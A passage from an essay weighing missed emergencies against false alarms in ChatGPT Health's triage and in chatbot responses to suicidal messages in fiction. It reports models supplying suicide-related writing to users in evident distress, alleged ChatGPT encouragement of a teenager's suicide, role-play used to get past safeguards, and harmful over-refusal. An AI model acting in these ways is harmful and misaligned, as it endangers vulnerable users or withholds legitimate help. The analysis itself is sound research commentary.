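The extra hits came without extra false alarms. A more lenient criterion alone would rarely achieve this, so something else probably improved as well. A rough calculation with the bell-curve model supports this. A system that ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency 95% of the time should catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the product caught 48%. The 85% is imprecise because there were only four emergency vignettes, but the gap is large.

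Yamin and colleagues acknowledge two caveats. First, at the same false-alarm rate, the product found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow, perhaps because it did not apply one cost ratio consistently. Second, nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the product. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its standing instructions, safeguards or exact configuration.

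Two more details weaken the case for a reluctance to refer. The ratios inferred from the models' default choices, including GPT-5-mini's, all favoured avoiding missed emergencies, so GPT-5-mini did not seem reluctant to refer when the researchers asked it plainly. The product also chose among four letters, while the models in the reanalysis answered yes or no. A model that is uncertain between C and D may well answer yes when the only alternative is no.

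Leaving out the 384 borderline cases also made the ranking task easier. Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, counting the borderline cases as emergencies and adding the supplementary scenarios. The models correctly ranked a random pair of cases 88% to 94% of the time, which is still good. With this wider definition of an emergency, the hit rate was 42% and the false-alarm rate was 8%.

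### How closely models follow a stated ratio

GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. For GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off, the inferred ratios stayed within a narrow band regardless of the prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme. Stating the threshold itself, such as 9% instead of a ratio of ten, gave similar results.

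A hospital that adopts such a system therefore can't assume that writing "ten to one" in the prompt will produce ten-to-one decisions. Even a model that follows the instruction can make wrong decisions, because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. If a model gives a 30% probability of an emergency to patients of whom only 10% have one, a threshold of 20% will send too many of them to hospital. The inferred ratios have the same weakness, because they describe how a model acts on its own probabilities, which may not match the patients' actual risk.

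As a workaround, Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians at a hospital review a modest sample of local cases and decide how much worse a miss is than an unneeded visit. Software could then find the probability threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of misses and unneeded visits in those cases, even if the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its estimates and real outcomes stays stable. Unlike the experiment with small models described earlier, it doesn't require retraining.

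The confidence figures that ChatGPT Health gave with its letter answers would not have helped. Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that the figures averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and that the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared answers to the same vignette. A threshold for sending someone to the emergency department also has to be applied to the probability of an emergency, which is different from confidence in a letter.

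### Did the answer format cause the misses?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

The most detailed reply comes from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models in four formats. The prompts either kept the original wording or retold the same facts in a patient's voice, and the models were either asked for a letter or allowed to answer freely. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each converted the free answers into letters. The table shows how often the models recommended less urgent care than D on the four emergency vignettes.

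| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 21% |

The 17% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and they used only the plainest variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had missed one of those four messages. But the results in the table differ even though the models and clinical facts are the same, so the format clearly matters.

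Requiring a model to answer with a letter can either increase or reduce missed emergencies. In an earlier experiment on an asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, and in every run when they answered freely. In the table, requiring a letter reduced the misses. The researchers first argued that natural conversation corrected the models' poor performance, but withdrew that claim after the second experiment.

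Every miss in free text was advice that the judges scored as C. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no measurements, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. It is debatable whether this counts as a miss. The advice is similar to asking for the readings before making a recommendation, except that the patient has to act on them alone. It does little harm if the check takes two minutes and the advice errs towards hospital when the patient can't do it. A clinician who reviewed two of these emergency responses considered them safe.

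Conditional advice can also leave the hardest judgement to the patient. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a person with heart disease who sometimes felt chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety and told the person to seek emergency care for new or severe chest pain. Clinicians counted this as a triage mistake because the urgent advice came second and applied only if the pain was new or severe. The patient already had a worrying symptom and had to decide whether it was severe enough for emergency care, which is harder than reading a glucose meter.

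The correct answers are also open to dispute. The clinician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department immediately. The three physicians in the original study thought the patient did, reasoning that low oxygen, rising carbon dioxide and weak airflow signal impending respiratory failure. One dissenting opinion is not enough to overturn their label, but 28 of the 33 misses count as misses only if that label is right. Without the asthma case, ChatGPT Health caught 27 of 32 emergencies, or 84%.

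In a follow-up study of three small open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. The classifiers did this almost perfectly while the model was processing the case, whatever the answer format, and less well when it was about to choose an answer letter. This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that models can rank patients well and still give the wrong recommendation, though none of the three models was the one behind ChatGPT Health.

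Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. Advice was not urgent enough in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses to high-risk questions, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's, based on 50 responses from each model. Advice was too urgent in 5% to 7% of all responses.

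### Which errors cost more: an example

Suppose a hospital could choose between ChatGPT Health, performing as it did on the 576 cases, and an invented system that sends people to the emergency department more readily, catching 97% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 20%. In the table, an unneeded emergency visit counts as one unit of harm.

| | ChatGPT Health: 48% caught, 10% false alarms | Lenient system: 97% caught, 20% false alarms |
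|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies, of 64 | 33 | 2 |
| Unneeded referrals, of 512 | 51 | 102 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | about 85 | about 104 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | about 218 | about 112 |

If the two errors are equally bad, ChatGPT Health is the better choice, although it misses half of the emergencies. If a miss is five times as bad as an unneeded referral, ChatGPT Health's errors are almost twice as bad in total as the lenient system's. The lenient system avoids about 31 misses and adds about 51 unneeded referrals, so it becomes the better choice when a miss is more than 51/31, or roughly 1.6, times as bad as an unneeded referral. Few people would put the ratio for untreated ketoacidosis anywhere near as low as 1.6, so the lenient system is the better choice on these cases even without an exact ratio.

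The calculation leaves out the 83 patients whom the product sent to a doctor's office when they should have stayed at home. Under the reanalysis's yes-or-no question, these cases count as correct because the patients were not sent to the emergency department. A fuller comparison would count each unneeded appointment as an error, with less weight than an unneeded emergency visit.

### What an unneeded visit costs

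Ramaswamy and colleagues write that over-triage mainly increases health care use. For the patient, that can mean a night in a waiting room, a bill, lost wages and a search for child care. Tests may find a harmless abnormality that needs more tests to rule out something worse. The visit may also reassure a frightened person, which offsets some of the harm.

An unneeded emergency visit can also delay other patients. If ten people are waiting for one doctor and another patient goes ahead of them and takes 15 minutes, their combined wait grows by two and a half hours. In an empty department, the same visit would delay nobody. Emergency staff see the sickest patients first, so someone with a sore throat usually goes to the back of the queue and delays hardly anyone. Someone whose symptoms sound alarming but who has no emergency is more likely to move ahead, and most of the product's unneeded referrals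 went to patients who did need medical attention soon.

The right balance between missing emergencies and sending people in unnecessarily therefore depends on the place and time. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. They recommend that a system ask for these priorities or, failing that, use a default that openly favours safety. But a user who sets the balance alone may ignore the people in the waiting room, who have no say in the conversation, and a company that sets it does not bear the harm to either the patient or the people waiting.

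The harm from a wrong recommendation also depends on how far it is from the right one. An unneeded emergency referral in this test often replaced an appointment that the patient needed within two days anyway, so the added burden was the difference between the two visits. A missed emergency meant a delay of a day or two, since the product did not tell any of these patients to stay at home. That delay could be fatal in ketoacidosis, which can worsen within hours, but might do little harm in a condition that changes slowly.

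Many people don't follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes one study in which 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the tool's advice. In another, 53% of patients whom a tool rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. If people with and without an emergency ignore the advice equally often, the benefit and the harm shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same. The threshold changes if users learn from repeated false alarms to ignore later warnings, because each false alarm then also reduces the benefit of later correct warnings.

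Some researchers set limits for both errors before they test a system. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set a limit of 5% for under-triage, meaning urgent cases that received advice that was not urgent enough, and 30% for over-triage. The system under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases, which exceeded the limit, but its over-triage rate was 11%, so a lower threshold for recommending urgent care might have met both limits. Such limits make the researchers' priorities public, but they don't show which of two passing systems is better. That still requires deciding how many times worse one error is than the other.

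### From vignettes to real users

The researchers chose the 576 cases, and 11% of them were emergencies. The share is probably much smaller among people who type health questions into a chatbot. One of the study's reviewers remarked that most queries are not urgent, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance. Suppose the share is 1%, and both systems keep the hit rates and false-alarm rates from the example. Among 10,000 users, ChatGPT Health would miss 52 emergencies and make 990 unneeded referrals, while the lenient system would miss 3 and make 1,980. If a miss is five times as bad as an unneeded visit, ChatGPT Health now does less harm, at 1,250 units against 1,995. The lenient system does less harm only if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as an unneeded visit.

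A ratio of 20 may still be reasonable when lives are at stake, but people could reasonably disagree about whether one caught emergency is worth that many unneeded visits. The choice was easier on the vignettes, where any ratio above 1.6 favoured the lenient system. The lenient system's predictive value, the share of its referrals that are real emergencies, would also fall, from 38% on the vignettes to less than 5% among these users.

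The error rates would also change, because they depend on which patients ask. ChatGPT Health sent none of the patients who could stay home to the emergency department, but it sent 22% of those who needed a doctor within two days. If 900 of the 9,900 users without an emergency needed a doctor that soon and the rest had milder complaints, it might make only about 200 unneeded referrals instead of 990. It could also catch more of the real emergencies. If half were as clear as the textbook ones and half resembled the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, it would catch about 74%.

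Real users also write differently from physicians. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) stresses that a patient does not know which details matter, while a physician writing a case has already selected them. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected incomplete messages to worsen the product's performance. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study that supports this expectation. In that study, a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but accuracy dropped sharply when real people supplied the information. Some users left out details or misread the reply, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term.

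Incomplete or clumsy descriptions can also produce more false alarms. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, 2,274 adults who had walked into an emergency department used an app to rate their own symptoms. The app classified 43% of them as "very urgent", while professional staff classified 14% that way. The app was not a chatbot, and these patients had already decided to seek emergency care, so we can't use these figures to predict how ChatGPT Health would perform. But they suggest that a system tested on clear, complete vignettes could err in either direction once patients describe their own symptoms.

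Measuring those errors would require following up with real users, including a random sample of those the chatbot did not refer to the emergency department. Without that sample, the company would see false alarms in hospital records but would rarely learn that the chatbot had told someone with an emergency to wait.

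## A suicidal message that may be fiction

The health chatbot in the previous section could treat every message as describing a real patient, but a chatbot helping someone write a story or play a role can't. When a character writes "Nobody should wait up for me", the user may also mean it. The usual protective action is to break off the story and give the number of a suicide helpline. A novelist can ignore a phone number, but the evidence supports calling a mistaken interruption harmless only for some ways of giving the number.

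### Who may have written the line

The user may be a writer working on a dark scene, or a person in danger who finds it easier to speak through a character than to say "I". The user may also be using the story as a pretext to get information that the chatbot would otherwise withhold. The table lists the likely effects of each response, based on reasoning rather than measurement.

| | Continue the story | Step out of the story | Ask whether it is about the user | Give a helpline number |
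|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer at work** | The scene gets written | The writer loses the thread and may feel accused | A short interruption, tiresome if every dark scene brings one | Clutter, or a lost reply if the number replaces it |
| **Person in danger, speaking through a character** | The person keeps talking, but the story may become a rehearsal | The person may feel noticed, or may lose the only way they had of talking about it | The person gets a chance to speak plainly, though some will say it is only a story | Useful to someone who is ready to call; others may take it as a brush-off |
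| **Story as a pretext** | The user may get dangerous information | The user doesn't get it this time, but may rephrase the request | Little gain, because the user has an answer ready | Useful only if the user is in danger too |

One person can fit all three rows. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who described using role-play to get past a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal.

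Asking the user worked well in the invented example of the police visit, but it works less well here. Suppose a filter has flagged 100 dark messages in stories. Eighty come from writers at work, ten from people in danger speaking through a character, and ten from people using a story as a pretext. The chatbot asks each user whether the scene is about their own life. Seven of the ten people speaking through a character give a worrying answer. Only one of the ten using a pretext does, because they came prepared to say "it's for a story." Eight of the writers also do, perhaps because they stay in character.

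Before the question, there was a 20% chance that the user was not simply a writer. A worrying answer raises that chance to 50%, but a reassuring answer lowers it only to 14%, and most of the people in that 14% are using fiction as a pretext. The question mainly identifies people who are willing to disclose their situation.

Withholding dangerous details, however the user answers, protects better against someone using fiction as a pretext. A novelist loses little, because a scene rarely needs information that would work as instructions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a version of this approach, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest where it safely can. The approach does less for someone speaking about themselves through a character, who may not be seeking dangerous details and may instead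 be harmed by a well-written farewell.

### How common suicidal messages are

The best-known base rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second uses a broader definition. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used the first figure and ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users to calculate a total of 1.2 million people a week.

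OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that they could change materially as its methods and its users changed. Rare events are especially hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in every 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if nobody was suicidal. OpenAI published no error rates for its detector but acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It also did not say whether a fictional character's suicidal words counted. Both figures could also be too low, because they leave out suicidal users who give no sign of danger.

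In its May 2026 update on context, OpenAI called such cases uncommon but gave no new rate, and Bentley et al. (2026) still relied on the figure of 1.2 million. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited more recent conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. A language model checked 20,000 sessions for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, classifying each session four times. It flagged 5.8% of sessions in a September 2025 sample, where one positive result was enough, and 2.2% in a December sample, where three were required. Some of the difference may be real, but the looser September rule would have produced a higher rate in any month.

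Both of Ash's rates are far above OpenAI's, partly because a session contains many messages and partly because people go to Ash to talk about their mental health. A writing assistant presumably has a base rate closer to ChatGPT's. The hypothetical filter from the first section caught 90% of dangerous messages and flagged 1% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.05%, it would catch 45 of the 50 dangerous messages in every 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 4% of its alarms would be real, compared with 15% at the base rate used earlier.

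The relevant rate for a story is how often a suicidal line in fiction comes from someone in danger. Even that 4% doesn't measure this, because none of these published rates separates fiction from other conversations. A dark scene is more likely than a recipe request to come from someone in danger, but a filter also makes most of its mistakes on dark scenes.

How many alarms count as false also depends on what "danger" means. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If danger meant death, almost every alarm would be false, including those clinicians raise. A helpline also serves people who are suffering but would survive the night, so it is better here to define danger as the user being in crisis.

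### What the audit of 20,000 conversations counted

Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can recommend a helpline. A separate classifier screens the user's messages, first with a lenient filter and then with a stricter check by a language model. If the check confirms a risk, the classifier shows a banner with crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues wanted to know how often both layers failed. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI.

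The judging model flagged 800 of the 20,000 sessions. In 456 of them the classifier had already detected a risk. Clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found suicidal or self-injury content in 80. In 77 of those 80, the conversational model had given crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent, and the users received no crisis resources during the session.

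In one of the three, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact a person they knew but didn't name a helpline. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm, also without giving a number. That user later commented that the urge had gone away and Ash had helped a great deal. The audit counts this session as a miss because no number appeared, although it may have had one of the better outcomes in the sample.

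The three missed sessions make up only 0.015% of all conversations, but that figure is a poor measure of the system because most conversations contained no risk. At most 536 sessions contained a risk that the judging model had noticed, counting the 80 that the psychologists confirmed and the 456 that the classifier had flagged. By the same measure, a chatbot that never gave anyone a helpline number would have failed in no more than 2.7% of conversations. The hit rate, the share of risky sessions that were caught, is more informative. If all 536 were real, the two layers together caught 99.4% of them, and the classifier alone caught 85%. If only half of the 456 were real, the combined hit rate would still be 99%, but the classifier's would fall to 74%.

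Stamatis and colleagues describe their failure rate as a lower bound, because nobody reviewed the sessions that the judging model had passed as harmless. In the December sample, fewer doubtful sessions also went to the psychologists. The audit provides little evidence about fiction, because users had consented to the use of their data and people on a mental health service have little reason to disguise their own distress as a story.

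The evaluation did not count false alarms. The psychologists never saw the 456 sessions in which the classifier and the judging model had both found a risk, and the published results leave out sessions that only the classifier flagged, so they don't show how many banners went to people in no danger. The number could be large, since even the judging model, a capable one, often saw danger where clinicians did not. Of the 344 sessions that only the judging model had flagged, the psychologists found no risk in 264, or 77%. That figure isn't the classifier's false-alarm rate, because the classifier had not flagged those sessions.

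### Why test sets show far more failures

The same researchers also ran Ash and several OpenAI models on four published sets of test questions. Nearly every answer was safe on two of the sets, but failure rates on the other two were far higher than in the audit. One set, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, contains requests for harmful information about self-harm and other subjects. Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the self-harm requests, and GPT-5.2 to 29%. When the requests included an innocent purpose, Ash's rate rose to 10%, while GPT-5.2's fell to 23%.

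Test questions are risky by design, unlike most real conversations. The tests also ran Ash's conversational model without its classifier. The two methods define failure differently too. A reply fails the test if it contains something harmful, and it fails the audit if it doesn't give the user crisis resources, so a harmful reply that included crisis resources would fail the test and pass the audit.

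The other set with high failure rates came from a study by McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND. In Harvard University's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), a co-author explains that 13 psychologists and psychiatrists rated 30 suicide-related questions by how far an answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. None of the chatbots answered the questions in the highest risk group, but ChatGPT still made both errors. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, it gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions, yet tended to avoid direct answers to low-risk questions about getting help, such as where to find good online resources for suicidal thoughts.

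Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. The table shows how often two of them answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 92% | 27% |
| Medium | 66% | 18% |
| High | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 answered too many of the high-risk questions. Ash answered none of them, but it also rarely answered harmless questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year. The paper's summary calls Ash's average of 11% across all 30 questions a rate of "enabling or harmful content", which counts a correct answer to a statistical question against a model. Some of the medium-risk questions ask for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts. A direct answer may be the best reply to these, though an indirect one can also be kind and useful. But a score that improves whenever a model says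 less rewards false alarms.

Other tests include users who are not in danger. Bentley, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built VERA-MH, in which one language model plays users whose suicide risk ranges from acute to none, and another scores the chatbot's replies against a rubric that clinicians wrote. Because some of the simulated users have no risk, the test could in principle detect a chatbot that treats everyone as an emergency. In a later comparison by Bentley et al., agreement was 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between clinicians and the scoring model, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians had mixed opinions on how realistic the simulated users seemed.

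Indirect signs of suicide risk are harder to recognise. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns for a benchmark by the company Mpathic. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Cases where a user speaks only through a character will usually be among the less clear ones.

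### When the story hides distress

The largest of these simulations comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. To help make the simulated users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

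Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide, but most were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. They also combined help and harm more often than before, for example by urging the user to seek support and then supplying the text the user had asked for. This is a modest improvement, since older models were more likely to supply the text without expressing any concern. However, a system that counts helpline numbers would record many of these mixed replies as successes.

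All the simulated users in the study were unwell, according to Axios. The study can therefore measure how often a model missed someone in distress, but not how often it would have interrupted a healthy novelist. A developer could improve its model's results by making it refuse every dark story. To rule that out, the test would need a matching group of users who ask for the same scenes but are in no danger.

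The scene alone is not enough to tell the two groups apart. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. An ordinary short story seldom needs a real friend's reaction, and a chatbot could reasonably ask about it. This detail is only a clue, since many novelists borrow from their own lives.

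Earlier messages provide further clues. OpenAI's May 2026 update trains ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress in a conversation when it interprets a request. In some high-risk cases, ChatGPT also keeps "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that it can consult for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The update should help the model tell real suicidal messages from fiction because it gives the model new evidence.

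OpenAI checked for side effects by comparing everyday chats with and without the summaries, and found no meaningful preference among users. The check is useful, but everyday chats contain few suicidal characters, and the people most likely to be harmed by a mistaken summary are those who often write dark fiction. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. If one of those errors attributed a character's wish to die to the user, the false alarm would carry over into later conversations.

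### How people take an interruption

Few researchers have measured what a mistaken intervention does to the person who receives it. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They read accounts of chatbots that had refused or redirected someone, and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral, though ratings varied widely within each group. Participants expected the effects to be worse in the first hours (3.49) than over the following weeks or months (4.07).

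These are opinions about other people's experiences, and only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal themselves. The accounts came mainly from news stories and online posts, which over-represent bad experiences, and they covered many kinds of refusal besides suicide. The survey suggests that people expect an interruption to hurt at first and do some good later, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

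Tang and colleagues also interviewed six users and ten professionals, who spoke more strongly. One user felt betrayed when a chatbot refused to help during an online quarrel, and said afterwards that it had seemed as if nobody could help. Another, told to see a doctor after a remark about ageing and alcohol, felt treated like a child and began to wonder what the system would do with his information. A user who discussed religious practice with ChatGPT found its refusals insulting and moved to another chatbot. But one man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, then later decided that it had been right and wished he had listened sooner.

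People agreed less on how a chatbot should step back. Some find a gentle change of subject kinder than a blunt refusal. One experienced user preferred the blunt refusal because she could at least tell that a safeguard had cut in, whereas the gentle approach "pollutes the voice" she had come to rely on. Her objection applies especially to stories. If a character suddenly talks like a counsellor, the writer loses the character, and a person in danger may not realise that the concern is meant for them.

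The fear that people will stop disclosing is also based on testimony. A professional told Tang and colleagues that clients sometimes said they would tell her nothing more after she had to report their suicidal intent. She could try to repair the relationship in later sessions, but she doubted a chatbot could. Ni and Yang (2025) coined the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" for the distress that a sudden cut-off may cause in someone already vulnerable. They argue for taking this harm seriously but don't measure it.

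In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), practising therapists and trainees assessed replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is contrary to clinical practice. Users may take this withdrawal as dismissal or abandonment, according to the paper. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* used a checklist by four licensed clinicians for a minimally adequate reply to someone in crisis. The checklist includes both specific resources, such as a hotline, and an invitation to continue the conversation. By that standard, giving a hotline number and ending the chat is an incomplete response, even when the danger is real.

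### The deaths and the case for acting early

If an AI system fails to recognize a real suicidal message, the user may die, and they may have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search was the cause.

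In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions AI remains a liability, research finds*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him advice about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI called the death tragic but denied responsibility. Platformer reports a later allegation that the company had instructed its model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. If the allegations are true, a helpline number would not have been enough, because the conversation itself was doing harm. In that case, ChatGPT needed to stop helping with the dangerous part and encourage Adam to talk to someone close to him. Alerting a parent is another possible response, but it can also be a mistake.

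OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*. A classifier had sometimes let content through because it underestimated the severity, and the company was "tuning those thresholds". Lowering the thresholds will, by itself, also block more harmless stories.

Clinicians have good reasons to act before they are certain. The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed generally supported referring people to human help, even though they knew it could feel like rejection. One reasoned that deferring to a professional is safest because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's other replies. The ethicist Canca, quoted by Northeastern University (2025), adds that self-harm and suicide can be impulsive, so even delaying access to harmful information helps. Such a delay holds up a novelist for an afternoon at most, and it may save someone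 who claims to be writing fiction but is in danger.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a form of early intervention that is less drastic than ending the chat. Crisis workers train ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask someone directly about suicidal thoughts, persuade them to accept help and then refer them to it. One participant in the primer's consultations suggested that a chatbot might be a gatekeeper. By the time gatekeepers make the referral, the conversation has given the person some reason to use it.

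Some users say that long conversations with a chatbot kept them alive. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) repeats the account of a woman who told the Boston Globe that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times. Neither her account nor the lawsuits can show how often this happens, because survivors can describe the conversations that helped them, but those that failed come to light mostly when a family finds them. Both kinds of account are still reasons for a chatbot not to simply go silent, and the woman's suggests that losing the conversation should count among the harms of a badly delivered warning.

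### Does a helpline number cost nothing when it is wrong?

A crisis line number beside the reply takes a second of attention from a writer who isn't in danger. None of the research above found measurable harm from seeing one. That is weak evidence, since none of it looked for such harm among novelists, but it would be surprising if a single line of text did much damage.

Giving a helpline number does more harm when it replaces an answer. Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' practices in February 2026. Google's policy for Gemini was to respond to high-risk prompts by directing the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Anthropic used a classifier to trigger a crisis banner in Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT combined hotline details with calming exercises. When they tried a worrying prompt, one chatbot replied with several paragraphs of sympathy and a choice of services,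 and another with a one-sentence refusal and a link. All of these responses would count as "giving a helpline number".

The way an AI system shows a helpline number can determine whether showing it does more good than harm. At OpenAI's message rate, the filter described earlier finds 45 people in danger and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The first section used invented values for showing the number: a benefit of 50 units in a real crisis and a harm of 1 unit otherwise. The benefits then total 2,250 units and the harms 1,000, so showing the number is worthwhile. If the system also breaks off the story, and this raises the harm to 3 units per false alarm, the harms total 3,000 and outweigh the benefits. If it instead shows the number in a discreet banner outside the story, and this lowers the harm to 0.2 units, the harms total 200 and the filter still finds the same 45 people.

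The benefit of showing a hotline number is also uncertain. Platformer points out that people can easily ignore the message. Some people in danger already know the number, and some avoid helplines because they fear a call will bring police or a forced hospital stay. One user told Tang and colleagues that calling 988, the US crisis line, had felt like an invasion of privacy because the line had checked her location. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* notes that some users would rather talk to the AI than be passed to a human service. In the invented example, showing the number isn't worthwhile if its benefit in a real crisis is less than about 22 times the harm of a false alarm.

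Some evidence suggests that a better referral would help more. In research that Saltz and Leibowicz cite, adolescents with depression and anxiety did significantly better with a "warm handoff", in which a provider connects the patient directly to the next service, than with an electronic referral. It is unknown whether a chatbot can do anything similar. A professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues proposed asking users which of two services they would be more likely to use, so that they make a choice instead of receiving an instruction. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Platformer that a button to call a hotline or message an emergency contact might work better than making people switch to their phone app.

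An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show who receives the false alarms. A rate of 1% across all messages may mean almost none for someone who asks for recipes and one on nearly every page for someone writing a novel about a suicide. Suppose a novelist sends 40 dark messages in an evening and a crisis line number appears under each. If the novelist is in fact in trouble, the first appearance provides nearly all the benefit. The other 39 interrupt the writer, who learns to stop reading them.

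Showing the number only once would avoid most of this, but Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation. A sensible rule would be to show the number again when the evidence changes, for example when the character takes on the user's own job or the user stops asking for edits. Ash's design comes close to what this requires, because its banner appears separately from the conversation. When a user mentions a suicide attempt from years ago and is in no present danger, the banner can appear while Ash continues with the subject.

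## Refusing a dangerous-sounding question from someone who needs the answer

Unlike adding a helpline number to an answer, refusing withholds the answer. The harms of refusing are hard to trace, so it looks free of risk. If a chatbot turns away a parent whose child has just swallowed a poison, the parent looks for help elsewhere, and nobody connects the lost minutes with the chatbot. By contrast, if the chatbot explains the poison to a user who then gives it to someone, the conversation may become evidence in a trial.

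Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, states that Claude should never regard an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". Refusals can keep people from important resources and delay legitimate work.

### What the person asking needs

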